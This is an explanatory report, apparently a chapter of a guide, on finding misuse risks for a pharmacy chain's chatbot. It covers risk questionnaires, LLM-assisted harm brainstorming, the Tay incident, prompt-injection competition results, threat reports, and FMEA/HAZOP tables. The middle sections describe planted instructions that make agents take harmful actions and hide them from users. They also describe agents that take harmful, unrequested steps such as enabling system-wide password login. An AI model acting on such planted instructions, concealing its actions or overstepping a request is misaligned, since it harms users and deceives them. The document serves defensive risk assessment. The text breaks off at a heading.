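A team can also start from a published taxonomy of risks and work out which risks apply. Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*, designed questionnaires for this at IBM. They took five risks from the company's AI Risk Atlas: made-up answers, toxic output, prompt injection, personal information in data, and limits on how a model may be used. A panel of five AI risk researchers, one of them a co-author, supplied fourteen conditions under which one of these risks deserves a closer look. The designers turned the conditions into questions for the stages of defining the use, obtaining the model, and fitting the model to the use.

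Piorkowski and colleagues give the example of a chatbot in a tourist visitor centre. The project owner answers that people will supply its input, that some of them might be malicious, and that those people could see its replies. Together these answers flag prompt injection as a "potential risk", which a reviewer then has to confirm or dismiss. Missing information can also count against the model. Piorkowski and colleagues would flag toxic output if the model's documentation didn't mention any screening of the training data for abusive content.

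The pharmacy chain could probably answer such questions in an afternoon. The one about the model's terms of use would usefully prompt it to ask its supplier about medical advice. But the method can find only what the taxonomy contains, and none of the five risks leads to the dog or the reseller. The questions about prompt injection are also worded to cover malicious users, not people who edit web pages, so a chatbot for staff only could go unflagged even if it read pages that anybody can change. Piorkowski and colleagues present an early design and report no trial of it, so we can't tell from their paper how much a team would miss.

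A little evidence suggests that impact-assessment forms help. In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), classroom teams filled in one of three existing forms for an imaginary video chatbot, which was either general-purpose or designed to interview job candidates. The study concluded that such forms could help people imagine harms.

#### Panels of lay people

Experts tend to miss harms outside their own experience. *Particip-AI* (2024) criticizes AI risk assessment for relying mostly on experts' opinions, and offers a way to survey the public about concrete uses instead. Respondents named harms that complemented experts' lists, such as distrust in AI and in institutions. They also considered what would happen if nobody built a given system, which affected their views on whether it should be built.

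That second question is useful because a refusal can also lead to harm, which a list of misuses won't include unless somebody asks. If the chatbot refuses to discuss a child's fever at two in the morning, the parent may ring the out-of-hours service or may guess what to do. For the pharmacy, a useful panel would include people who care for a relative, people who take many medicines and people who have difficulty reading English.

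### Language models as a source of ideas

Several research groups have built tools in which a language model proposes uses or harms for people to review. These tools reliably produce longer lists, but it is harder to establish whether the lists are better.

AHA! builds a grid much like the pharmacy's, with stakeholders down the side and kinds of error across the top. For each cell it generates the start of a short scene, such as a job applicant whom a hiring system has wrongly rejected, for a person or a language model to complete. Buçinca and colleagues gave the scenes to 98 crowd workers and to GPT-3, an early language model, for five systems that sorted or flagged things, none of them a chatbot. They collected 4,113 answers and judged only 7% to be nonsense or not a harm. For a system that diagnoses disease, the crowd's answers covered an average of 8.2 distinct kinds of harm per stakeholder,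 GPT-3's covered 7.7, and the two sets combined covered 11.0.

Some of that gain comes from having more answers, since the combined list drew on six per scene and each separate list on three. But the two sources also differed in the harms they described. Reputational damage and legal trouble came up more often in the crowd's answers, while poor service and lost opportunities came up more often in GPT-3's, so it seems sensible to use both.

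A footnote in the AHA! paper may be more useful for finding misuses than the main result. In pilot runs, some scenes didn't specify what people would do with the system's output, and both the crowd and GPT-3 responded by describing problematic uses. The researchers wanted consequences instead, so they specified the use in each scene. A team looking for misuses could deliberately leave it unspecified.

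In *ExploreGen*, Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to list uses of a technology, and tested this on facial recognition. They prompted it with 46 areas of life, from education to farming, because a general request tends to return only the best-known uses. The model produced 138 uses and labelled eight of them unlikely. Each of the others seemed realistic to a majority of the 25 practitioners who reviewed them, and the practitioners rarely encountered about half of the uses in their own work. The list also covered 72 of the 75 uses that the researchers had found in published articles, though the criteria for a match were fairly loose.

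This is good evidence of breadth, but published uses are the easier ones to list, and GPT-4's training data probably described many of them. Herdel and colleagues acknowledge that covering every possible use is practically unattainable. They also found that the developers in their study considered most of the uses only slightly to moderately risky for society, although the tool classified 55% of them as prohibited or high-risk under the AI Act. Legal class and danger to society are different measures, but it would still be unwise to let developers prune the list alone.

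Farsight works inside the program where a developer writes instructions for a model. It shows news reports of related incidents and an editable tree of possible uses, stakeholders and harms. Wang and colleagues compared it with a simplified version and with a written guide that combined Microsoft's advice on modelling harms with a published taxonomy. Fourteen people tried each of the three, and listed harms without help before and after. On average, people listed 2.4 more harms after using Farsight and 3.0 more after using the simplified version. The guide made almost no difference.

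Seven raters, four of whom co-wrote the paper, saw no significant change in how likely or severe the harms were. But they agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance would predict, so they could easily have missed a real difference. More encouragingly, after using Farsight, more participants thought about misuse, people who never use the product, and harm from features that work as intended. Both tests took place in the same session, however, so this habit may not last.

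These three studies mostly concerned people working alone, whereas a release usually involves a team. Govers and colleagues ran ten workshops with 54 participants, some with an AI assistant and some without. The teams considered either a companion chatbot or a system for allocating donated kidneys. Teams working on the companion produced 48% more entries with the assistant, but this figure includes benefits and remedies. The number of risks was 20% higher (96 versus 80). Outside raters judged the risks listed with the assistant more plausible and more severe, on average, than those listed without it.

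For the kidney system, the number of risks rose only from 42 to 46, with no clear gain in plausibility or severity. (The paper reports an overall increase of 22% for kidneys, but its counts rose from 98 to 138, which is 41%.) The pharmacy product is a chatbot, but most of its dangers come from medicine, so the kidney result may be the better guide. The sample is small, with only a few workshops for each system.

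Most participants in those workshops wanted to think of their own ideas first and turned to the assistant when they got stuck. The risks people thought of themselves were more about society and the long term, while the assistant's were mostly about what the model could or couldn't do. One participant noticed that the team became less critical of the assistant's suggestions when time was short. The chain should therefore fill in its grid by hand first, then ask a model to look for what is missing, and leave an hour to argue about the answers.

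Three of these studies used GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, which are far behind today's models. A current model would probably suggest more and better entries, but people would still have to review them. The nine professionals whom Buçinca and colleagues interviewed about AHA! found harms they wouldn't have thought of, but warned that the tool could replace the work of imagining harms with the demanding work of reviewing them.

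Some tools connect imagined harms to real ones. *RiskLens* (2026) describes Farsight's incident reports alongside BLIP, which collects and summarizes undesirable consequences of technology from online articles. Participants in workshops run by Govers and colleagues liked seeing real cases, such as romance fraud involving chatbots, but some of Farsight's users found its reports irrelevant to what they were building.

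### How lists go wrong

If the security team writes the list alone, it is likely to include only malicious actors and omit the confused patient, who may well be the most common source of harm. Counting the well-meaning actors is a quick check, since a list without any is incomplete.

Another check is whether any listed use injures someone who has never opened the app, such as the father in the grid, who takes the tablets while someone else does the typing. Bystanders are easy to leave out because they don't appear in user research and don't complain to customer service.

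Many entries name a harm without explaining how it could happen. "Privacy breach" could be listed for almost any product, and an engineer couldn't tell from it what to change. Govers and colleagues told their teams to write each risk so that another developer could understand it and act on it. By that standard, "mental health" was too vague for a companion chatbot, but a relationship in which the chatbot flatters the user was specific enough. For the pharmacy, "a son who knows his father's password sees a medicine the father had kept private" is specific enough. If after ten minutes nobody can explain how a harm could happen, the team should move it to a separate list of open questions rather than delete it, because an expert may know how.

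A list can also be too long for anyone to read. Buçinca and colleagues reduced their 4,113 answers to just over 50 kinds of harm. Much of the repetition probably came from the columns of their grid. For most of the five systems, people described different kinds of harm when the system wrongly flagged something than when it wrongly missed something. The kinds of harm did not differ significantly by whether the error happened once or repeatedly, or by whether it was called egregious. A team should keep a column only if it adds new entries.

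### When to merge and when to stop

Two entries should be merged if they use the same function by the same route and a single safeguard would stop both. The merged entry keeps the worst harm and lists everyone who could suffer it. For example, a husband and a son who each use a shared password to order refills on a relative's account belong in one entry, because proper access for carers would deal with both. A thief who orders refills with a stolen password needs a separate entry, because access for carers would not stop him. In its draft, NIST likewise notes that a criminal gang and a government might use the same model capability in different ways, and so need separate profiles.

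Deciding when to stop is harder, because no list is ever complete and a team that has run out of ideas may just be tired. In workshops run by Govers and colleagues, the kidney teams had particular trouble with getting stuck, even though kidney allocation carries many risks. Running out of ideas is therefore poor evidence that a team has finished. A better rule is to continue until every cell in the grid contains either a misuse case or a written reason for leaving it empty, and then to hold two further sessions, with different people and different methods. The team stops if neither session produces a case that would need a new safeguard. The chain might use a panel of carers for one session and exploratory red teaming for the other. If either produces such a case, the team adds it to the list and starts the count of two sessions again.

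The choice of two is a judgement, and a developer whose product could kill many people should choose a higher number. NIST's draft asks developers to record how they chose their profiles and why they consider the coverage adequate, and notes from the last two sessions would provide much of that record. The list also has to stay open after release. Barrett and colleagues recommend reviewing it at planned milestones and at least once a year, and giving staff and outsiders a way to report misuse. The chain should review it sooner if the chatbot gains a tool, the supplier changes the model, or a pharmacist notices that three customers in one week have made the same unusual request.

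## How chatbots are manipulated and misused in practice

The people who wrote the pharmacy chain's list of misuses relied on their imagination and experience. The chain can also compare the list with what people have actually done, because companies have run chatbots in public for about a decade and researchers have attacked them in large organized tests.

Manipulating a chatbot means getting it to behave in a way its developer tried to prevent. A lot of misuse, such as the reseller's refill requests, involves no manipulation. Measurements of how often manipulation succeeds don't count this kind of misuse, so the chain has to detect it another way.

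### Who manipulates a chatbot, and through what

| Who does it | What they act on | Example at the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| **A user** | The conversation | A customer falsely claims to be a nurse to get dosing advice |
| **A third party** | Material the chatbot reads | Somebody hides an instruction in a manufacturer's web page |
| **A crowd** | What the chatbot learns from its users | Sellers of a supplement give top ratings to every answer that mentions it |
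| **Someone with access to the model** | The model or its training data | A supplier's employee retrains the model to recommend one brand |

Users can lie about who they are or why they are asking, and the chatbot usually cannot check. They can also approach a forbidden subject gradually, asking in each message for slightly more than the chatbot has already given. No single message has to look alarming, so a filter that checks messages one at a time may miss the attempt.

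Prompt injection works because a language model receives the developer's instructions, the customer's question and the text of a web page as one sequence of words, and can't reliably distinguish instructions it should follow from text it should only use as information. NIST also calls this "agent hijacking" when the target is an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools. The customer may not notice the attack, and the attacker has no account that the companies involved could close.

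A crowd of users can change how a chatbot behaves only if the chatbot adapts to its users. The pharmacy's chatbot doesn't, but it would if the chain used customers' ratings to adjust its answers.

Few outsiders can alter a rented model, but anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its parameters, and retrain it to stop refusing requests. The chain should find out who at the supplier and among its own staff can change its model or the standing instructions, and whether anybody would notice a change.

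### Tay

Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that imitated a teenage girl, on Twitter in March 2016. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*, Tay's website said "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". Within 24 hours, users got it to post racist and sexist abuse, and Microsoft took it offline.

In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), the Microsoft research executive Peter Lee wrote that the team behind Tay had built in filters, run user studies with varied groups and stress-tested the chatbot. The company also had experience with XiaoIce, a similar chatbot popular in China. Lee said the team had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked the particular attack that a coordinated group then carried out.

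Some of the worst posts by Microsoft's chatbot Tay came from users telling it to repeat their words, according to Neowin. People usually describe Tay as having learned bad behaviour from a crowd, but that explains only part of the abuse. Microsoft didn't publish enough detail to show how much came from each route, but the distinction affects the remedy, because turning off learning would have left the repeat function in place.

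Tay's designers had thought about abusive users, but it seems that they had not thought enough about users who would work together to embarrass Microsoft. If they had crossed "hostile group" with "repeats what users type" in a grid like the pharmacy's, they would probably have noticed this risk. That is easier to see in hindsight, and a team in 2016 had few public failures to learn from.

Microsoft also accidentally re-released Tay on 30 March while testing it, and the chatbot posted about drugs before the company shut it down, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. Developers therefore need to account for the possibility that a test version could reach the public.

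### How often manipulation succeeds

In a three-week public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, 464 people tried to manipulate AI agents by planting instructions in emails, files and web pages that the agents would read. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 271,588 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent carried out a specified harmful action and concealed this in its reply to the user. Software checked the action, and an automated judge scored the reply.

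In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to look for urgent emails. An instruction hidden in a fake marketing email causes the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user sees a summary that looks normal and misses the deadline.

All 13 models failed at least once. Failure rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents that called tools for tasks such as shopping, finance and healthcare, which are the closest to the pharmacy chatbot, failed most often, in 4.8% of attempts. Agents that operated a computer screen failed in 3.1% of attempts and coding agents in 2.5%.

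Participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to trigger. Real attackers usually lack this information, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks limited to a single turn. But the rates count every trial as an attempt, and participants could test an idea as often as they liked before submitting it for judging. Counting only the 67,634 submitted attacks gives a higher success rate of 12.8%.

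One attack template from the competition, in 63 nearly identical versions, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. When the researchers took the attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models, 44% to 81% worked, depending on the model. Attacks that had beaten weaker models were much less effective against strong ones, and none of those that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 worked on Opus 4.5. The pharmacy chain would probably be somewhat safer renting a more robust model, but an attack that worked on a rival's chatbot might still work on its own.

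#### Typed attacks and planted ones

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier and larger competition, in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. An attempt succeeded if it got an agent to break a stated policy, and more than 62,000 did. On average, attacks typed directly by the user succeeded 5.7% of the time, compared with 27.1% for attacks planted in third-party material. When the goal was to make the agent take a forbidden action, the rates were 4.2% for direct attacks and 36.8% for planted ones.

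These averages can't be simple shares of all attempts, because 62,000 of 1.8 million is only about 3.4%. The gap between typed and planted attacks is therefore more informative than either percentage.

OpenAI found a similar gap in its own tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). OpenAI built a model to generate direct attacks, and about 0.05% of them worked. Instructions hidden in content that agents processed worked 3.77% of the time on average. OpenAI used different attacks in the two tests, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, a pharmacy chain with limited time for testing should probably spend more of it on the manufacturers' web pages than on customers who lie.

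#### Why one model has several success rates

Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5% of attempts during the competition. Dziemian and colleagues later ran 2,679 selected attacks that had each beaten at least one model, and 2.5% of them worked on Opus 4.5. On a different Gray Swan benchmark, a single "very strong" attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, and an attacker with 100 attempts succeeded 63% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The highest of these figures is more than a hundred times the lowest, but they don't conflict, because they depend on how good the attacks were and how many an attacker could make.

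Manipulation can also succeed more often in longer conversations. The testing company Promptfoo tried to jailbreak GPT-5.2, that is, to talk it out of its restrictions. Its success rate rose from a baseline of 4.3% to 78.5% when the attempts continued over many turns, VentureBeat reported. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a Cisco study of closed models, found that single-message and many-turn tests ranked the models differently, so a buyer who looked only at single-message scores could choose a model that is weaker in long conversations.

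Models' resistance to manipulation is changing quickly. In a Gray Swan test that allowed 15 attempts, the attack success rate fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for its successor, Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. No attack succeeded in 129 scenarios where Opus 5 acted as a browser agent. In September 2026, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an outside benchmark of resistance to planted instructions.

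The browser result applies to Anthropic's own software, but the pharmacy chain has built its own, and the software around a model can measurably change how it behaves. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on the company's website, where safety instructions accompany each conversation, than when testers reached the model directly without any such instructions. A business that rents a model has to write its own.

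Suppliers are also hard to compare because they publish different things. VentureBeat compared their safety documents in 2026 and found that Anthropic gave success rates for repeated attack attempts, while OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5 from an internal test with known attacks. Google published no injection results for Gemini 3. The chain should ask each supplier how many attempts each attacker had, what counted as success and who ran the tests, because a percentage isn't much use without those answers.

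### Harm with no adversary

An AI system can also harm a customer when nobody is attacking it. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in computer-use agents, which operate a computer by reading the screen, clicking and typing.

They began with 66 ordinary tasks. For each, a language model proposed harms that could plausibly happen along the way and slightly reworded the user's instruction to make them more likely. This produced 361 starting points. The new wording had to be something a real user might ask, and it couldn't request the harm. An agent then carried out the instruction on a test computer. If no harm resulted, the software revised the wording and tried again, up to ten times.

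In one example, the user wants to set up an account with limited access, but the agent turns on password login for the entire system, which makes the machine easier to break into. Jones and colleagues counted a case only if the agent appeared to have misread what the user wanted and then taken the harmful step on purpose. They excluded slips such as clicking "Delete" instead of "Save", although these can also harm the user.

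For Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small and cheap model, the search found a harmful wording for up to 72.5% of the starting points in basic system tasks and 60.8% in tasks that used several applications. About a tenth of all its starting points led to harm that the automated judge rated high or critical. The more capable Opus 4.5 did no better on a sample of 120 starting points, where the search succeeded for 85.0% of those in system tasks and 86.7% of those in multi-application tasks.

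These percentages do not measure how often ordinary requests lead to harm. For Haiku, the researchers kept only tasks that had caused no harm in repeated runs with the original wording, and most of the successful cases needed at least one revision. The user in each scenario has no harmful intent, but the experiment included a persistent search for wording that would lead to harm. The automated judge also overcounted harmful cases. Three researchers reviewed a set of cases it had labeled harmful and upheld 79.5% of them.

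Jones and colleagues also took 117 instructions that people had confirmed were harmless in wording but harmful in effect, and ran each one unchanged three times on each of seven other agents. Depending on the agent, between 35% and 54% of the instructions caused harm at least once. This shows that the problem wasn't limited to one model, but it doesn't give a rate for everyday use, because the researchers had selected instructions that had already caused harm elsewhere.

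Vague requests were a recurring cause of accidents. For example, an agent asked to tidy up might delete far more than the user meant. The pharmacy chatbot has two tools instead of a whole computer, which rules out most of these accidents. But if a customer packing for a holiday asks it to order everything she'll need, it might request every medicine in her order history, including one her doctor has stopped. A filter for hostile messages wouldn't catch this, because her request isn't hostile.

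### What the records count and what they miss

Only studies of large collections of conversations provide a total number of uses with which to compare the harmful ones. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used software to classify a sample of more than a million conversations, so that no researcher had to read them. Most messages were unrelated to work, and nearly 80% of conversations involved practical guidance, information or writing.

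The pharmacy chain can use such a study to predict what customers will ask for besides medicines. It is much less useful for finding misuse, because the software classifies requests without information about why people made them or what they did next. The sample also excluded people who gave their age as under 18, so it would have missed the schoolboy with his French homework.

Protecting users' privacy can hide rare misuse. Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described in 2024, groups conversations by topic and discards groups small enough that someone might identify the people in them. This step may remove a misuse that only a handful of people have tried. In the same year, Zhao, Ren and colleagues released WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations that a team can read directly. Its users agreed to be recorded in return for free access to a chatbot, so careful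 fraudsters are unlikely to have taken part.

#### Threat reports

Developers' threat reports describe users' motives, which the conversation studies lack, because investigators follow suspicious accounts and work out what their owners were trying to achieve. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. These involved cyberattacks, surveillance, influence campaigns, fraud, conventional weapons, biological misuse and illicit distillation, which means training another model on Claude's output without permission. Anthropic states that these are the most notable and novel cases it has found rather than typical ones, so they show what misuse is possible but not how common it is.

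Some of OpenAI's cases are closer to the pharmacy's concerns. In August 2026, the company banned accounts linked to a scam operation in Poipet, Cambodia, that used ChatGPT for romance fraud, fake investments and police impersonation, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. Impersonating a pharmacy similarly exploits the name of an organization that people trust.

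Threat reports can also show how little the model contributed. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a sham expert institute that seems to have reached relatively few people despite its elaborate construction. In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* described two more campaigns, one built around a fake research centre in Latin America. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) explains that much of what the centre published was apparently original work by local employees who didn't know that Russians were running it. Counting the campaign as AI-written would therefore overstate the chatbot's role.

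Google's threat researchers publish similar reports. Their February 2026 report covered attempts to copy the Gemini model by asking it large numbers of questions. It also described how groups linked to governments used Gemini for research and phishing.

Each company can report only what it detected on its own service. These reports omit people who avoided detection and anyone who ran a downloaded model on a private computer. They would almost certainly omit the pharmacy's reseller too. The company that supplies the model probably sees the whole pharmacy chain as one business customer, so the chain can't rely on its supplier to catch the reseller.

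#### Incident databases and the MITRE study

The AI Incident Database collects reports, mostly from the news, of harm or near-harm involving AI. It groups them by event, so its 28 reports about Microsoft's chatbot Tay count as one incident. Its coverage depends on what journalists find interesting, so it favours famous companies and bizarre conversations. For example, a customer who takes a double dose of medicine after using a pharmacy chatbot will probably go to hospital without telling a reporter, and the doctor may never learn that a chatbot was involved.

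Stanley and Lettie (2024), in *Emerging Risks and Mitigations for Public Chatbots*, used the database to build a checklist for MITRE, an American research organization. In June 2024, they searched it for "chatbot" and "LLM" (large language model) and found 135 incidents. They kept the 52 in which a conversational system's output had led to harm or, according to the reports, could have. They sorted the causes into ten categories. Seven concern inappropriate content, such as false information, bad advice, leaks of sensitive data and commitments the company never meant to make. The other three concern chatbots that present themselves as people or companions, including those that form emotional bonds with users.

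Stanley and Lettie studied the risks of generated text, so they excluded incidents in which the text played no part, such as breaches of account security. This was reasonable for their purpose, but a pharmacy using their checklist will miss the risk of a thief logging in with a stolen password. They also warn that for most incidents affecting users' wellbeing, the harm described in news reports was presumed without firm evidence. Nobody knows how many conversations took place in the same period, so the 52 incidents can't be used to calculate a rate.

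The study is also more than two years old, and nearly all the incidents it covers involve something a chatbot wrote. A chatbot that places orders can cause harm in ways that were rare when Stanley and Lettie did their search.

### Comparing the list with the records

The chain should have two people separately compare its list with these records and mark every event that could happen at the pharmacy with the same function and by the same route. Matching events by industry would miss relevant cases. For example, Air Canada had to pay damages after its chatbot misinformed a passenger about refunds, and the pharmacy's customers will certainly ask similar questions, such as whether they can return an unopened box of tablets.

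A first comparison might produce the results below.

| Use or misuse | On the list? | In the records? | What the chain does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person thinking of suicide asks which tablets are dangerous | No | Deaths and lawsuits after conversations about suicide with other chatbots | Adds it, and deals with it first |
| A customer relies on a wrong answer about refunds | No | The Air Canada case | Adds it |
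| A joker gets the chatbot to agree to an absurd price | No | A chatbot that agreed to sell a car for $1 | Adds it |
| A customer asks for "everything I'll need" and gets a medicine her doctor has stopped | No | Similar failures in tests of computer-use agents | Adds it |
| A political group writes propaganda with the chatbot | No | Several threat reports | Leaves it out and records why |
| A fraudster writes messages in the chain's name | Yes | Scams that impersonated the police | Keeps it |
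| An outsider plants an instruction in a web page | Yes | Thousands of successes in competitions | Keeps it |
| A customer resells his sleeping tablets | Yes | None found | Keeps it and checks its own refill records |
| A son finds a medicine his father had kept private | Yes | None found | Keeps it and asks customer service about complaints |
| A dog owner asks for a dose of human painkillers | Yes | None found | Keeps it and asks the counter staff |

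The propaganda entry needs a written reason because the pharmacy chatbot may well be able to write propaganda. A political group could get the same text more easily from a general-purpose assistant, so the chatbot adds almost nothing to the group's abilities. That argument wouldn't apply to the fraudster's message if the chatbot's knowledge of the pharmacy chain's style made the fraud more convincing.

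When the team finds that an entry is missing, it should find out why. Here, the team missed both the refund and the absurd price because everybody was thinking about medicines, and the grid had no column for explaining the chain's prices and policies. Adding one entry for each known incident would leave the rest of that column empty, so the team should add the column and work through every actor again. It should also add a row for the person thinking of suicide. If the new entries require new safeguards, the team has to restart its count of sessions that produce nothing new.

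For each of the three entries that never appeared in the records, the team should work out which record would have contained the event if it had happened. The reseller would probably not appear in any public record. A father whose son has read his order history is unlikely to report it to a newspaper. Software that classifies conversations might file the dog's painkiller under pets or health without flagging any danger. The team should not delete any of these entries just because the records don't mention them.

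Failing to find a use is stronger evidence that it is rare when the search covers records where it would probably appear. If the chain runs a supervised trial with 5,000 conversations and staff find no questions about animals, it could reasonably lower its estimate of how often dog owners will ask. It should still keep the entry, because one wrong answer could kill a dog. The reseller would be harder to detect in a trial of the chatbot. To find him, the chain would do better to search several years of refill records for customers who always order on the first permitted day, then ask its pharmacists which of them have a good reason.

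## Examining each component with FMEA and HAZOP

The pharmacy chain's list of misuses starts from people and what they might do with the chatbot, whereas FMEA and HAZOP start from the product. The team goes through the chatbot's parts, or the things it should do, and works out how each could go wrong. This can reveal failures that nobody has reported or thought of in a workshop.

### Failures, component by component

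Each row of an FMEA table covers one *failure mode*, a way in which a component can fail to do its job. The row also lists the effect on the whole system, the likely cause and any existing control. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025), which includes FMEA and HAZOP in a catalogue of strategies for protecting systems built on language models, describes FMEA as bottom-up because the analyst starts with the component and works towards the effect. Four rows for the pharmacy could look like this.

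| Component | Failure mode | Effect | Cause | Existing control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Order-history tool** | Returns an old strength as the latest order | The chatbot requests the wrong strength | A doctor changed the dose and nobody cancelled the old prescription | The pharmacist's review |
| **Software that fetches manufacturers' web pages** | Supplies an out-of-date page | A customer gets advice the manufacturer has withdrawn | The software kept an old copy | None |
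| **Refill tool** | Sends the same request twice | A customer gets twice the supply | The connection drops and the chatbot tries again | The pharmacist's review |
| **Pharmacist's review** | Approves a wrong request | A customer receives the wrong medicine | Forty requests arrive in an hour | The customer reads the label |

Many teams also score the rows to decide which to fix first. Even without scores, the last column shows that the pharmacist is the only control in two rows. The pharmacist is also the failing component in another row, so on a busy afternoon the two rows that rely on the pharmacist lose their protection together.

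*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes a version of FMEA called AI-FMEA, which adds the signals that would let an engineer notice each failure. For the pharmacist's review, a useful signal would be the time spent on each request, since a run of three-second approvals suggests that nobody is reading the requests. AI-FMEA also includes adversarial conditions as a source of failure, along with data, models, tools and how an organization is run.

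### Guide words and deliberate causes

In a HAZOP, the team applies each guide word to a statement of what should happen and looks for the causes and consequences of the resulting deviation. Some combinations make no sense, and the team skips them.

In the pharmacy example, one intention is that the chatbot tells account holders about their own orders. It could tell the wrong person or describe the wrong order, so the guide word "other than" produces two rows in the table. The table also has a column for deliberate causes, which a traditional HAZOP doesn't need.

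| Guide word | Deviation | Accidental cause | Deliberate cause | Would one safeguard deal with both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No** | The chatbot tells a customer she has no order when she has one | The database is down, and the chatbot treats the missing reply as an empty list | Somebody floods the service with requests until the database stops responding | Yes: the chatbot says that it can't reach the records |
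| **As well as** | She gets her order details and something else | The tool also returns the order of a customer at the same address | An outsider edits a manufacturer's web page so that the chatbot adds a link to a false payment page | No: restricting the tool to one account leaves the link in place |
| **Part of** | The answer leaves out an item | The chatbot shortens a long list | A thief with her password orders an extra medicine and adds a delivery note telling the chatbot not to mention it | Yes: the app shows the full list straight from the database |
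| **Other than** (the account holder) | Somebody else learns about the order | She stayed logged in on a shared tablet | A former partner knows her password | No: automatic log-out does not stop someone who can log in again |
| **Other than** (that person's own order) | She learns about another customer's order | She mistypes an order number | She types a neighbour's order number on purpose | Yes: the tool uses the logged-in account and ignores order numbers from anyone else's |

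With the new column added, two rows need another safeguard. For the "as well as" row, the chain could remove any link that doesn't lead to its own website. For the row about the former partner, it could alert the customer to a login from a new device.

The other three rows can keep their safeguards, but the team may have to reconsider how serious those failures are. For example, a team that had dismissed "part of" as a nuisance would have to rate it as more serious. A chatbot that shortens a list by accident could leave out any item, even hand cream, but the thief makes it leave out the one the customer most needs to see.

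### Failure modes in medical chatbots

*Safety Assurance for Patient-Facing Clinical Conversational Agents (CAs)*, a doctoral thesis at the University of York (Aftab, 2025), applies methods of this kind to medical chatbots, including one in use in British hospitals. The thesis begins with a taxonomy of failure modes, which gives analysts specific failures to look for.

The taxonomy has four categories: software, hardware, user and environment. Aftab took them from the SHEL model, which aviation safety specialists use to study how people and machines interact. The chatbots in the thesis are pipelines of separate programs, so the software category follows the pipeline's stages. One program turns speech into text, another works out what the user wants, a third chooses the next action and a fourth produces the reply. The software category also includes the design of the conversation. Letting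 people type freely about suicidal thoughts is a failure mode if the chatbot can't deal with such messages, even when every program works as specified.

This scheme treats users and their surroundings as possible causes of a system failure, not as things that fail. Examples include an accent, a noisy room or a patient who withholds something out of concern for privacy. The rule is useful because developers might otherwise record "user error" as the cause and investigate no further.

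Aftab separates *non-understanding*, when the chatbot can't match a message to any meaning, from *misunderstanding*, when it picks the wrong meaning and carries on. Non-understanding is annoying but visible. In an example of misunderstanding that the thesis takes from earlier research, a user said her husband was losing consciousness, and the assistant asked for his name and looked up his contact details.

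Misunderstandings also spread down the pipeline. Aftab built a small symptom checker. In one test, after it had finished asking about abdominal pain, the next message was "Now I want to check flashing lights." The chatbot recorded that the patient had flashing lights in front of the eyes, without asking about them. The program that interprets messages had misclassified the request as an answer, and the next program accepted it.

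Aftab intends each failure to belong to exactly one category, but the thesis lists a mix-up between Benazepril, a blood-pressure medicine, and Benadryl, an antihistamine, under speech recognition in one part and under understanding in another. This hardly matters if a team uses the taxonomy as a checklist, but it would distort a count of failures by category.

### A classifier that had only seen symptoms

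One of Aftab's experiments shows how little we may learn about unintended use from a good test score. Aftab trained a classifier on 5,661 short messages to sort them into 25 symptoms, such as knee pain or a cough. It correctly sorted 99.4% of another 1,000 messages from the same collection.

Aftab then gave it 1,000 messages unrelated to medicine. The classifier had no category for "none of these", so it mislabelled all of them. It labelled "am i connected to wifi" as feeling cold, a question about a microwave's warranty as a skin issue, and one about casino odds as a sports injury. A developer could not have predicted these errors from the 99.4% figure.

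The remedy was to measure the classifier's uncertainty. Aftab ran each message through it 100 times, switching off a different random selection of its internal units each time, and averaged the probabilities it gave to the 25 symptoms. The spread of those averages can be summarized by their entropy:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p₂₅ log p₂₅)

Here p₁ to p₂₅ are the averaged probabilities. Entropy is zero when one symptom has all the probability and highest when all 25 are equally likely. It averaged 0.098 for the medical messages and 2.025 for the unrelated ones. A chatbot could therefore ask the user to rephrase, or hand the conversation over to a person, whenever the entropy exceeded a threshold.

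The gap between the averages is large, but Aftab does not report how many messages a given threshold would misclassify. Individual scores can be closer together than the averages. A message about waking up with vertigo scored 0.507, and the one about wifi scored 1.057.

The unrelated messages were also easy cases, whereas the pharmacy's dangerous questions are likely to resemble the intended ones. A question about giving a painkiller to a dog has the same drug name as an ordinary question and nearly the same wording, so a detector that catches questions about casino odds might well miss it. The chain's FMEA table shouldn't list a high score on customers' ordinary questions as a control against any other kind of question.

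### A wrong dose of insulin, or none

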